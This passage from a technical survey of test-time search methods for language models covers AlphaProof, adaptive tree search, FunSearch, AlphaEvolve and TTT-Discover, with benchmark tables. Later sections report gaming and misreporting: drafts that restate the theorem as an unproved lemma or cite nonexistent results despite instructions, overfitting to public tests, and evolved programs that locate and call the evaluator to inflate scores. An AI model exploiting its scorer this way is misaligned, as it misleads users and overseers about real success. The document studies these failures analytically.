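| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
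| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The results don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of a larger budget, because the longest plain search used only 12 TPU-hours. Increasing the budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems. Training on variants used up to 1,000 times that 12-hour budget and added another 14.6 points. If plain search had kept improving at the same rate per doubling, it would have added about 12. Its gains may well have flattened out before then, but the table doesn't include a plain search with the larger budget.

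AlphaProof's best-known result came from the 2024 IMO. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them with searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

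AlphaProof then proved three of the five, including Problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants, far longer than contestants have. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

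### Updating the generator during the search

*Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to programming with much less computation. The system searches a tree of candidate programs and scores each by the fraction of tests it passes. If no program passes every test, the system adjusts an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, to make the better programs more likely and the worse ones less likely. It then continues the search with the adjusted model and discards the adapter when it finishes the problem.

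This method doesn't need easier variants, because a program that passes six of ten tests is still a useful example, whereas a Lean proof is either complete or not.

On 175 recent programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.4% with a single attempt, 37.1% with tree search alone, and 37.7% with best-of-20, so tree search alone had no advantage over best-of-20. Updating the model during the search raised the score to 49.7%. This comparison isolates the effect of learning better than AlphaProof's table does. In a separate test on formal Putnam problems, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter prover from 9.0% to 30.2%, but that gain combines the effects of search and learning.

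The quality of the scorer still matters. On a set of competition problems without a formal checker, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.4% when the model scored its own solutions, and to 36.2% when GPT-5 scored them.

### What the checker guarantees

An exact verifier makes no errors, which removes the term that grows with n from Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-n. The kernel is no more likely to accept a false proof after a million failed attempts, so drawing more candidates can't make the final result worse.

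The value estimates that guide AlphaProof can still be wrong. If they are, the search may use its whole budget on dead ends and find no proof, but it won't return an invalid one.

This guarantee holds only if the program submits the finished proof to the right check. To handle subgoals and disproofs, AlphaProof's software adds private axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) that would be unsound in ordinary mathematics. One of them turns a disproof of any statement into a proof of it. A search that managed to use this axiom could prove anything. Hubert and colleagues therefore run each finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

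A later DeepMind system shows what can happen without a strict check. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises drafts of whole proofs. In the full version, Gemini can call AlphaProof to fill gaps, and a second language model ranks the drafts to help decide which to develop. On problems the system failed to solve, the highest-ranked drafts often put the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on "established results" that didn't exist. The model kept restating the theorem as a lemma even when told not to.

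The ranking model had therefore ranked drafts highly when they looked nearly complete but contained little real progress, an example of over-optimizing the ranking. None of these drafts could count as a solution, because Lean treats a draft with an unproved lemma as unfinished.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

An exact checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Hubert and colleagues corrected miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, because some of its statements were false and others had assumptions that contradicted each other. Contradictory assumptions make a theorem trivially provable, since anything follows from a contradiction.

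AlphaProof Nexus ran into the same issue in research mathematics. Two of the problems it attempted, from a catalog of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, referred to the "density" of a set without specifying which of several definitions applied. The system found proofs under one definition, and mathematicians then realized that the questions were meant to use others. It later solved the corrected versions too. It also solved a problem from a list by Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample was valid.

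A system that attempts many hard problems will prove a disproportionate number of misstated ones, because an error can make a problem much easier. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal statements are easy because they are misstated, and a system proves all of them along with 2% of the other 980. About half of its roughly 40 proofs are then of the wrong theorem, even though 98% of the statements were correct. The kernel accepts both kinds of proof, and a more powerful search doesn't fix the misstatements.

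In the system used by Tsoukalas and colleagues, the user marks which parts of the file may be edited, and a validator checks that the system hasn't changed the theorem in an unsafe way. Gemini translated 492 conjectures about integer sequences, and the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms. People then reviewed the results and confirmed 44 new proofs of correctly stated conjectures.

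A much larger case followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

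The reviewers also used several proof checkers. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Although the proof was certified, the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it.

### Later provers with and without formal search

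Some later systems kept AlphaProof's basic method. *Aristotle* (2025) also uses Monte Carlo tree search over Lean tactics with a learned value function, and can give the generator an informal proof to follow. *NanoProof* (2026), an open system of the same general type, solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version of the benchmark with two TPU-minutes per problem, but *NanoProof* used less than one ten-thousandth of the computation.

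Other provers search over units larger than a single tactic. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that provers range from those that add one tactic at a time to those that sketch the whole proof and then fill it in. AlphaProof Nexus is at the sketching end of this range. Its full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each.

The simplest version of Nexus then solved the same nine problems. It runs several copies of Gemini independently, and each revises its own draft proof using Lean's error messages, with no search tree or help from AlphaProof. It cost more on the hardest problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues see this as part of a shift from specialized systems to simple loops around stronger language models. But they compared the versions only on problems that the full version had already solved, so the simple version could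 not have solved more.

Other systems work without a formal checker. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 model, using a trained verifier and evolutionary search, scored above the human gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad. This is the company's own account. When OpenAI announced that a model had solved the planar unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry, it relied on mathematicians to review the result, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*. Formal search is therefore no longer necessary for olympiad-level or even research-level results, but systems without it need another way to find errors.

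### A strong search with little reach

AlphaProof can spend days on one target, compare thousands of possible continuations and retrain its own generator when it gets stuck. It is stronger than many systems people would readily call agents, but its reach, meaning what its moves can affect, is much smaller. A tactic changes a proof state, and the program can save that state and return to it after trying something else.

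Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. AlphaProof runs each tactic in Lean and gets its actual result, whereas RAP relied on a language model's predictions. Unlike a chess program, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move before the proof is complete, so it can keep one search tree throughout and return to any part of it after a bad move, losing only the computation spent on that move.

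The software around the search, not the search algorithm, limits what the search can reach. AlphaProof's environment restricts the time and resources a tactic can use. Lean files are also programs, so one from an untrusted source can contain malicious code. The groups that checked the Riemann proof guarded against this by exporting it to a form that couldn't run code, so the file couldn't interfere with its own verification.

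## Sampling that adapts to feedback: adaptive branching tree search

Ordinary programming offers feedback much like Lean's error messages, because software can run a candidate answer on some tests and show the generator which ones failed. The search can then use its next call to the generator either to get a new answer to the original prompt or to revise an existing answer.

### Fresh answers and revisions

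Repeated sampling, another name for independent sampling, uses every call to generate a new answer. Sequential refinement generates one answer and uses the remaining calls to revise it, with the earlier attempts and their test results in each new prompt. Misaki and colleagues describe both as trees, with the original prompt at the root and a complete answer at every other node. With six calls, repeated sampling produces the widest possible tree, with six answers directly below the root, while sequential refinement produces the deepest, a single chain of six answers.

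Repeated sampling does not build on a program that passes nine tests out of ten, while sequential refinement can use all its model calls patching a program whose basic approach is wrong. The better choice depends on the task. With 128 calls to GPT-4o, repeated sampling solved 37.9% of the programming problems in the CodeContest benchmark, and sequential refinement solved 30.1%. But in a machine-learning competition to predict the properties of transparent conductors, sequential refinement produced the more accurate model.

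A revision depends on feedback more directly than a step in beam search does, because the generator's prompt includes the test results. For example, the prompt may show that the program returned 5 when the test expected 7. A correction that the generator would almost never write from the original prompt may then become its most likely output. The base distribution is therefore a poor guide to how likely a particular revision is.

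### A tree that can widen anywhere

Misaki and colleagues at Sakana AI developed Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS) to combine the two strategies. Standard tree search expands each node once and adds a fixed number of children (five in the version they used for comparison). AB-MCTS has no such limit, because every node has an extra option, called GEN, to generate another child.

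Each round starts at the root, where the program chooses between GEN and the existing answers:

- If it chooses GEN, the generator writes a fresh answer from the original prompt.
- If it chooses an existing answer, it moves to that answer and chooses again, this time between writing another revision of it and following one of the revisions already there.
- If it reaches an answer with no revisions, the generator writes the first one.

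The program then tests the new answer and adds its score to the records along the path. It doesn't need a simulation phase, because every node is a complete answer that the tests can score immediately.

AB-MCTS chooses between these options with Thompson sampling, because the UCT rule ranks a node by past visits and GEN has no node of its own. For each option, the program keeps a probability distribution over the next answer's score. It draws one score at random from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw. An option with a low average can still be chosen if its distribution is wide, which happens when the program has little evidence about it.

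The randomness also makes it easier to explore several branches in parallel, because different draws can lead to different branches. This matters most when scoring is slow, as in MLE-Bench, where testing one candidate can take up to an hour on a GPU.

### One decision, worked through

AB-MCTS has two variants, which estimate these distributions differently. The node-aggregation variant keeps one record for generating a new child and another for continuing with any existing child. For scores between 0 and 1, it can describe each record with a Beta distribution, which has parameters α and β and a mean of α/(α + β). Both parameters start at 0.5. After each answer, the program adds the score to α and 1 minus the score to β.

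Suppose the generator has written three fresh programs that passed 80%, 0% and 20% of the tests. The scores add up to 1 and the shortfalls to 2, so the record for fresh answers is Beta(1.5, 2.5), with a mean of 0.375. It has also written two revisions of the best program that passed 90% and 70%. Their record is Beta(2.1, 0.9), with a mean of 0.7.

Always choosing the option with the higher mean would lead to a revision. Under Thompson sampling, the draw for a fresh answer is still higher about 16% of the time, because with only three scores for one option and two for the other, both distributions are wide. If the next revision fails every test, the distribution for revising becomes Beta(2.1, 1.9), its mean falls to 0.525, and the chance of a fresh answer doubles to about 32%. If the original averages had come from ten times as many scores, the chance of a fresh answer would be less than one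 in a thousand.

If the program decides to continue, it uses the same kind of draw to choose which existing answer to develop.

### Borrowing evidence between branches

In the node-aggregation variant, good revisions give the program no information about fresh answers. The mixed-model variant links them. It treats each existing answer and everything descended from it as a group, and models the score r of a new answer in group j as

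r = α_j + noise, where α_j = μ + group variation.

Here α_j is the quality of the group (not the Beta parameter), and μ is the average quality across groups, which reflects how hard the task is for the generator. The GEN option counts as a new group. Its expected score is μ, which the program estimates from all the other groups, and its distribution is wider than theirs because it has no scores yet.

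If three first attempts and their revisions have mostly scored around 0.8, the program therefore predicts that a fourth attempt will also score fairly well. If everything so far has scored near zero, it predicts low scores for both options, but the fresh attempt has a better chance of the highest draw because its distribution is wider. The drawback is that the program has to fit a statistical model by simulation at each node it passes through, whereas updating a Beta distribution takes two additions.

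### Only the best answer counts

Statisticians call the choice between options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In the usual version, the player keeps the winnings from every pull, so each pull of a bad machine is a loss. Similarly, when a hospital compares two drugs, the patients who get the worse one suffer for it.

A search over answers keeps only its best result. If 127 programs fail and one is correct, the user gets the correct one, provided the scorer can identify it. A poor intermediate answer only uses up part of the budget, as long as the program runs in isolation. The search can therefore tolerate far more failed experiments than a hospital can.

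This also means an option with a lower average can be the better one to pursue. Suppose one option has produced a hundred answers, half scoring 0.2 and half 0.8, while another has produced a hundred that all scored 0.6. Their records are Beta(50.5, 50.5) and Beta(60.5, 40.5), so the draws fall close to 0.5 and 0.6. The program chooses the steady option more than nine times in ten, although only the erratic one has produced a 0.8.

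The problem arises because the Beta distribution narrows as scores accumulate, even when the scores remain widely spread. Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that this update rule is normally used for yes-or-no outcomes, but say it worked well in practice. They also tested a Gaussian version, which estimates the spread of the scores as well as their average, so it should sample the erratic option more often.

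### Results with one model

The main experiments used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024, with up to 128 calls per problem. The ARC-AGI tests used the first version of the puzzle benchmark. The models wrote Python code for each puzzle's rule, and the program could submit two answers.

| Method | CodeContest, GPT-4o | CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
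| Repeated sampling | 37.9% | 43.2% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Sequential refinement | 30.1% | 41.6% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Standard tree search | 37.5% | 43.8% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| AB-MCTS, mixed model | 40.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% | 16.0% |
| AB-MCTS, Gaussian | 40.2% | 43.4% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| AB-MCTS, Beta | 40.4% | 44.8% | 14.0% | 16.6% |

On CodeContest with GPT-4o, all three versions of AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling by more than two points. With DeepSeek-V3 the lead was smaller, and the Gaussian version finished slightly behind standard tree search. On ARC-AGI, repeated sampling did best with both models. When Misaki and colleagues extended the ARC-AGI test to 512 calls with DeepSeek-V3, AB-MCTS kept improving after repeated sampling began to level off, and eventually overtook it.

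The claim that AB-MCTS is consistently superior is based on its having the best average rank across benchmarks and models. Average rank doesn't show how large the differences were, and many were only a point or two. The results support the more limited claim that AB-MCTS was rarely far behind the best method, while each simple strategy did badly in at least one case.

The three MLE-Bench competitions fit that description. Misaki and colleagues tested only the mixed-model variant there:

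| Method (GPT-4o) | Transparent conductors (error) | Author identification (error) | Pizza requests (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.065 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Sequential refinement | 0.059 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Standard tree search | 0.076 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| AB-MCTS, mixed model | 0.060 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

A different baseline did best in each competition, and AB-MCTS matched it, beat it or came very close. But each figure comes from a single run, and with only three competitions, one or two lucky candidates could change how the methods rank.

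### Choosing between models as well

A later version adds a third choice, which model to call. Each node has a separate GEN option for each model, and Thompson sampling shifts the budget toward whichever model is doing well on the current problem. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test on 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 250 calls per puzzle. The search scored each program by how many example grids it transformed correctly.

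With OpenAI's o4-mini, repeated sampling found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles and AB-MCTS found one for 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the AB-MCTS figure to just over 30%. On one puzzle that no single model had solved, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, and the other two models used it as a hint to find a correct one.

On the same benchmark, Land had found that passing hints between calls made the answers worse on hard puzzles. AB-MCTS is partly protected against this because it can return to the root at any time and generate an answer that no earlier attempt has influenced. Neither project compared shared and independent attempts in a way that shows which effect is larger.

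These percentages measure coverage, but the benchmark allows only two submissions. When Sakana AI picked two with a simple rule that favored high-scoring programs from late in the search, the three-model system solved 19.2%. For at least 13 puzzles, the tree contained a correct program that the rule didn't select.

### Tests by developers of rival methods

Two groups have since compared AB-MCTS with methods of their own. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, tested it on repairing faulty Python programs. They first built complete trees of possible repairs, with three proposed edits to each program and up to four edits in a row. Each search method then explored the same 5,001 trees, all of which contained a working fix, and the comparison counted how much it generated before finding one:

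| Method | Revised programs | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTriage (Sharony and colleagues) | 11.5 | 15,000 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.6 | 18,100 |
| REx | 14.9 | 17,000 |
| Random choice | 16.5 | 19,000 |
| Highest pass rate first | 17.0 | 17,200 |

REx is an earlier method that applies Thompson sampling to the fraction of tests passed. AB-MCTS needed 12% fewer revisions than random choice, but only about 5% fewer tokens. It also used more tokens than REx, so the ranking depends on whether one measures the budget in revisions or tokens.

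Always developing the program that passed the most tests took slightly more revisions than choosing at random. Sharony and colleagues explain that pass rates can mislead because, of two programs that pass the same number of tests, one may have a single small error while the other has several faults that interact. In their method, CodeTriage, a small language model reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and each proposed edit, and predicts how many more edits a fix will take. In a separate test, removing all of this text raised the average number of revisions from 11.8 to 17.1.

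The fixed trees limit what the experiment shows about AB-MCTS. No program could have more than three revisions, so the ability to widen without limit could make little difference. CodeTriage's advantage was also much smaller when it guided eleven other models on starting programs that might have no fix within reach. With up to 36 revisions, CodeTriage repaired 88.9% of the programs, and AB-MCTS with Beta distributions repaired 88.4%.

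AB-MCTS did much worse in mathematics. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave each method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem and used a learned reward model as the scorer. With Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest level of MATH500, the mixed-model variant averaged 32.6% across the three budgets, compared with 42.7% for repeated sampling. Misaki and colleagues designed AB-MCTS to use whole solutions as nodes. When the nodes were single reasoning steps instead, the variant's average fell to 17.1%, below the 22.4% scored by a single answer with no search.

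The most likely explanation is that the generator had very little new information to use when revising. A failed test identifies which input went wrong, but in this experiment the program only appended a sentence asking the generator to think about the problem again. Sequential refinement averaged 24.5%, barely better than a single answer, so the calls AB-MCTS used for revisions probably helped very little. Miyamoto and colleagues emphasize another weakness, which is that AB-MCTS ignores its remaining budget and so may open new branches when there are too few tokens left to develop them. Their method explores less as the budget runs down, and it averaged 43.4%, less than a percentage point above repeated sampling. In the code-repair test, the same method needed more revisions than AB-MCTS (15.7 against 14.6).

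### Public tests and hidden tests

A search can optimize only the scores available during the search. In programming contests, those scores come from the public tests printed with the problem, while hidden tests determine whether a solution is accepted. A program can pass every public test and still be too slow for large inputs or mishandle a case those tests don't cover.

Suppose 2% of fresh programs are correct, and another 3% are wrong but pass all the public tests. A hundred draws contain a correct program 87% of the time. But the search can't use the public tests to tell correct programs from wrong ones that pass, so a random choice among the passing programs is right only 40% of the time. A thousand draws raise coverage to nearly 100% but leave the success rate at 40%.

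Independent sampling uses the public tests only to choose the final program, while adaptive search also uses them to guide revisions. If a program fails because it ignores negative numbers, a revision may handle negative numbers properly, or it may add a special case that returns the expected answer for the failed example. Both revisions raise the score by the same amount. Adaptive search may therefore produce more wrong programs that pass the public tests than repeated sampling does, and Thompson sampling will direct more of the budget to their branches. Once a program passes every public test, revisions have no failures left to correct.

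In these experiments, the effect wasn't strong enough to make more search harmful. Misaki and colleagues used public tests to guide the search on CodeContest and LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed all the hidden tests. Success rose with the number of calls, up to the limit of 128. In ARC-AGI-2, the example grids serve as public tests and the final grid as the hidden one. Some of the drop from 30% to 19.2% probably comes from programs that fit every example with the wrong rule, although a poor selection method could also have contributed.

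For the machine-learning competitions in MLE-Bench, Misaki and colleagues trained models on 80% of the public data and used the other 20% for the validation scores visible during the search. They then measured the winning model on hidden data. Picking the model with the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good it is. If a hundred models are equally good and each validation score has a typical random error of one percentage point, the top-scoring model will look about 2.5 points better than it is. This apparent improvement disappears on the hidden data, though the chosen model is no worse than the others.

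The code-repair test avoided this gap by letting every method see the full test suite, which isn't possible in a contest or for a company with unknown future users. In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap with a learned scorer. They trained their models on problems with all the tests available, and used the resulting attempts to train a reward model. On new problems, only public tests guide the search, and the reward model helps judge the final candidates. Such a scorer may recognize a special case that the public tests reward, but the search can over-optimize a learned scorer too.

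## Evolving programs against an evaluator: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AB-MCTS revises an answer along one branch at a time. Evolutionary program search keeps a population of earlier programs and can include several unrelated ones in the same prompt to the generator. It also tends to run longer, sometimes for millions of calls on a single problem.

Before the search starts, a person writes a simple working program and an evaluator, which is a scorer that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, divide the loop that follows into five stages:

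1. The search software picks a parent from the population, usually a program with a high score.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, the task description and often a few other good programs.
3. The generator proposes a change to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The software stores the new program and its score, so that it can become a parent later.

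A common test problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple starting program could place 25 equal circles in a five-by-five grid and put a small one in a gap between four of them, for a total of about 2.54. The generator might then produce a version with staggered rows, and a later call might add a routine that adjusts every circle numerically. The best programs reach about 2.636.

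*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop in terms of natural selection, with the generator supplying mutations and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. Older genetic programming altered programs using handwritten rules, which were hard to design. A language model can instead propose the kind of change a programmer might make.

### Keeping the population varied

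If the software always picked the highest-scoring parents, the population would soon fill with variations on one early success. Many systems therefore divide the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands of up to five programs each. After every 50 new programs, the software copied the top 10% of each island to its neighbors.

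A method called MAP-Elites sorts programs by features other than score and keeps the best program in each category. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A short program can then survive even if a longer one scores higher.

### From single functions to whole files

Google DeepMind's FunSearch established the approach in 2023. It evolved one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using a small language model and millions of samples. One of its targets was the cap set problem, the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension without putting three on a line. FunSearch found larger sets than mathematicians had known. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this was the first time functions written by a language model had helped discover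 provably correct new knowledge on an open scientific problem.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. The user marks the parts of the code that may change. A fast Gemini model produces most of the candidates, and a stronger one makes occasional, better suggestions.

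FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. To reduce the total computing time, it tests candidates in stages of increasing difficulty and drops those that do badly. Suppose a full test takes 100 minutes and a one-minute test eliminates 90% of candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes 11,000 minutes instead of 100,000. As with pruning in beam search, the early tests can eliminate a program that would have done well later.

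For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than programs that are themselves the answer. Each program received the best construction found so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, in which to improve it. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialized in fine adjustments. On more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

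### Matrix multiplication with 48 products

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The usual method for 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

The starting program used gradient descent to look for multiplication procedures. The evaluator ran each evolved version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and the fraction of runs that reached that number. A change that made the program reach 49 more reliably could therefore raise its score before any run reached 48. The evaluator also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the procedure would be exact. After 15 mutations, the program found a 48-multiplication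 procedure for complex-valued matrices.

Whether this was new depends on what one requires of the procedure. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that people already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods don't work recursively on larger matrices. One way to save multiplications uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The last two products each involve only one row or one column, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 multiplications, which is also 48. But the identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices, so it doesn't work when the entries are themselves blocks.

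The claim is therefore that AlphaEvolve found the first 48-multiplication procedure for complex matrices that also works on blocks. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2. The 48-multiplication procedure uses about 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's at each level of recursion, or about 10% fewer for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices.

### A scheduling rule for data centers

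A second result, now in daily use at Google, is a short formula that ranks the data center machines that could take a new job. A machine may run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula using a simulator built on past workloads. Google deployed it across all its data centers after it outperformed the existing rule on workloads not used in the search. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

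The design also limited the harm a bad formula could do. The formula ranks only machines the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a poor ranking wastes capacity but doesn't put the job on a machine that can't run it.

Novikov and colleagues tested the system's components on matrix multiplication by removing them one at a time. In separate tests, they used only a small model, left out background on the problem, evolved only one function, stopped the system from evolving its own prompts, or gave the generator the same starting program every time. Each change made the results worse, averaged over three runs. Always showing the same starting program is close to independent sampling, so reusing earlier programs improved results on this task at the same budget. It also helped on the sphere problem.

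### Training the generator during the search

AlphaEvolve changes the generator's prompts but not its weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which also trains the generator on its attempts at the problem, much as AlphaProof trains on variants of a theorem.

A run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts. In each round, the software picks eight earlier solutions, and the generator makes 64 attempts to improve each of them. The software picks using a variant of the PUCT rule, which values each solution by the best result that came from it rather than the average. After each round, reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of added weights. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model.

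Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which can favor safe attempts over rare breakthroughs. TTT-Discover instead maximizes the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best results. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.1 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time. Their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.19. With β = 10, the objective divided by β is 0.6 for the first strategy and 0.77 for the second, so training would favor the second.

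Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of reusing earlier solutions in a competition to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The table gives the best running time in microseconds:

| | Reuses earlier programs | Starts over each time |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the generator | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Keeps the generator fixed | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Training barely helped when every attempt started over, but it cut the running time by about 42% when attempts could build on earlier programs. Building on earlier programs without training cut it by about 61%. Only the two together beat the best human entry, which ran in 1,371 microseconds. These figures come from one task and one run per setting, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

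### Comparisons with repeated sampling

Best-of-25,600, the lower-right entry in that table, uses as many samples as a full TTT-Discover run but did far worse there. It was surprisingly strong, though, on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where the aim is to lower an upper bound on a constant. The best human bound was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924. Best-of-25,600 reached 0.380906, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached only 0.380965 with the same number of samples, although its long prompts caused many answers to be cut off.

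Training also uses compute, so two methods that draw the same number of samples can differ in total compute. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) raises this objection and reports that performance in its code-generation tests peaked after one or two training steps, then fell. It suggests that long training is worthwhile mainly when useful rewards are rare. However, its runs used only 320 attempts, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600.

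In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) matched token budgets instead. They compared 12 simple evolutionary searches on five tasks with repeated sampling that always started from the same program. On each task, several of the searches beat repeated sampling, but which ones did so varied by task. Most of them beat it on the traveling-salesperson problem, but most did worse than it on circle packing. A developer choosing one search in advance could easily have done worse than repeated sampling.

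In the evolutionary searches, new candidates became more alike as a run went on. Rules that rejected near-duplicates made the population more varied but didn't reliably improve the best score. The score of the first 15 candidates better predicted how a run would end. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore used part of the budget for repeated sampling and started the evolution from the best results. This raised the final scores of three established systems by 2% to 21% without increasing the total budget.

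Producing fewer candidates and working longer on each can also help. Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, whose generator is a coding agent that can run and debug a program before submitting it. On circle packing with 40 million tokens, Vesper produced about 450 programs and reached a score of 2.63599. OpenEvolve produced about 1,500 with the same underlying model and reached 2.54142, which is the score of the five-by-five grid with one small circle in a gap. The comparison covers a single problem, with two runs per setting.

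*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The winning program descended from the starting program in a median of only six steps in mathematics and four in programming contests. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner. About 30% of the lines of code the generator added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The most common change was to adjust a numerical setting, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

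### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Evolved programs can score well on an evaluator without doing what its designer wanted. The mildest form of this failure is overfitting to the visible tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored winning contest programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems they studied had overfitted on at least 30% of problems. On one problem, a run with the system ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while a run with OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

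A program can also follow every stated rule and still be less useful than its score suggests. The organizers of the graphics-chip competition noted that the winning TTT-Discover program stored some numbers at reduced precision. The lower precision was within the competition's tolerances but might cause errors in a full application.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found more direct exploitation on a task called CloudCast, which asks for an algorithm that moves data between cloud providers cheaply. The score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Genuine solutions scored about 0.01, a cost of about $99, but some candidates scored above 0.015, a cost of less than $66. One the researchers inspected searched the program that had called it for the evaluation code, so that it could score several possible answers and return the best. Such an algorithm would be useless in practice because there would be no evaluator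 to call.

Every CloudCast result above 0.015 was removed. Such a cutoff misses exploits with believable scores and could reject a real breakthrough. Circle packing is safer because geometry gives a convenient upper limit on the score, which few open problems have. The areas of 26 circles in a unit square can't add up to more than 1, so their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. The scores above ten billion in some of Vesper's runs therefore had to be false.

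Writing a better evaluator is slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and scoring rules that would guide it toward valid solutions.

### How one false score spreads

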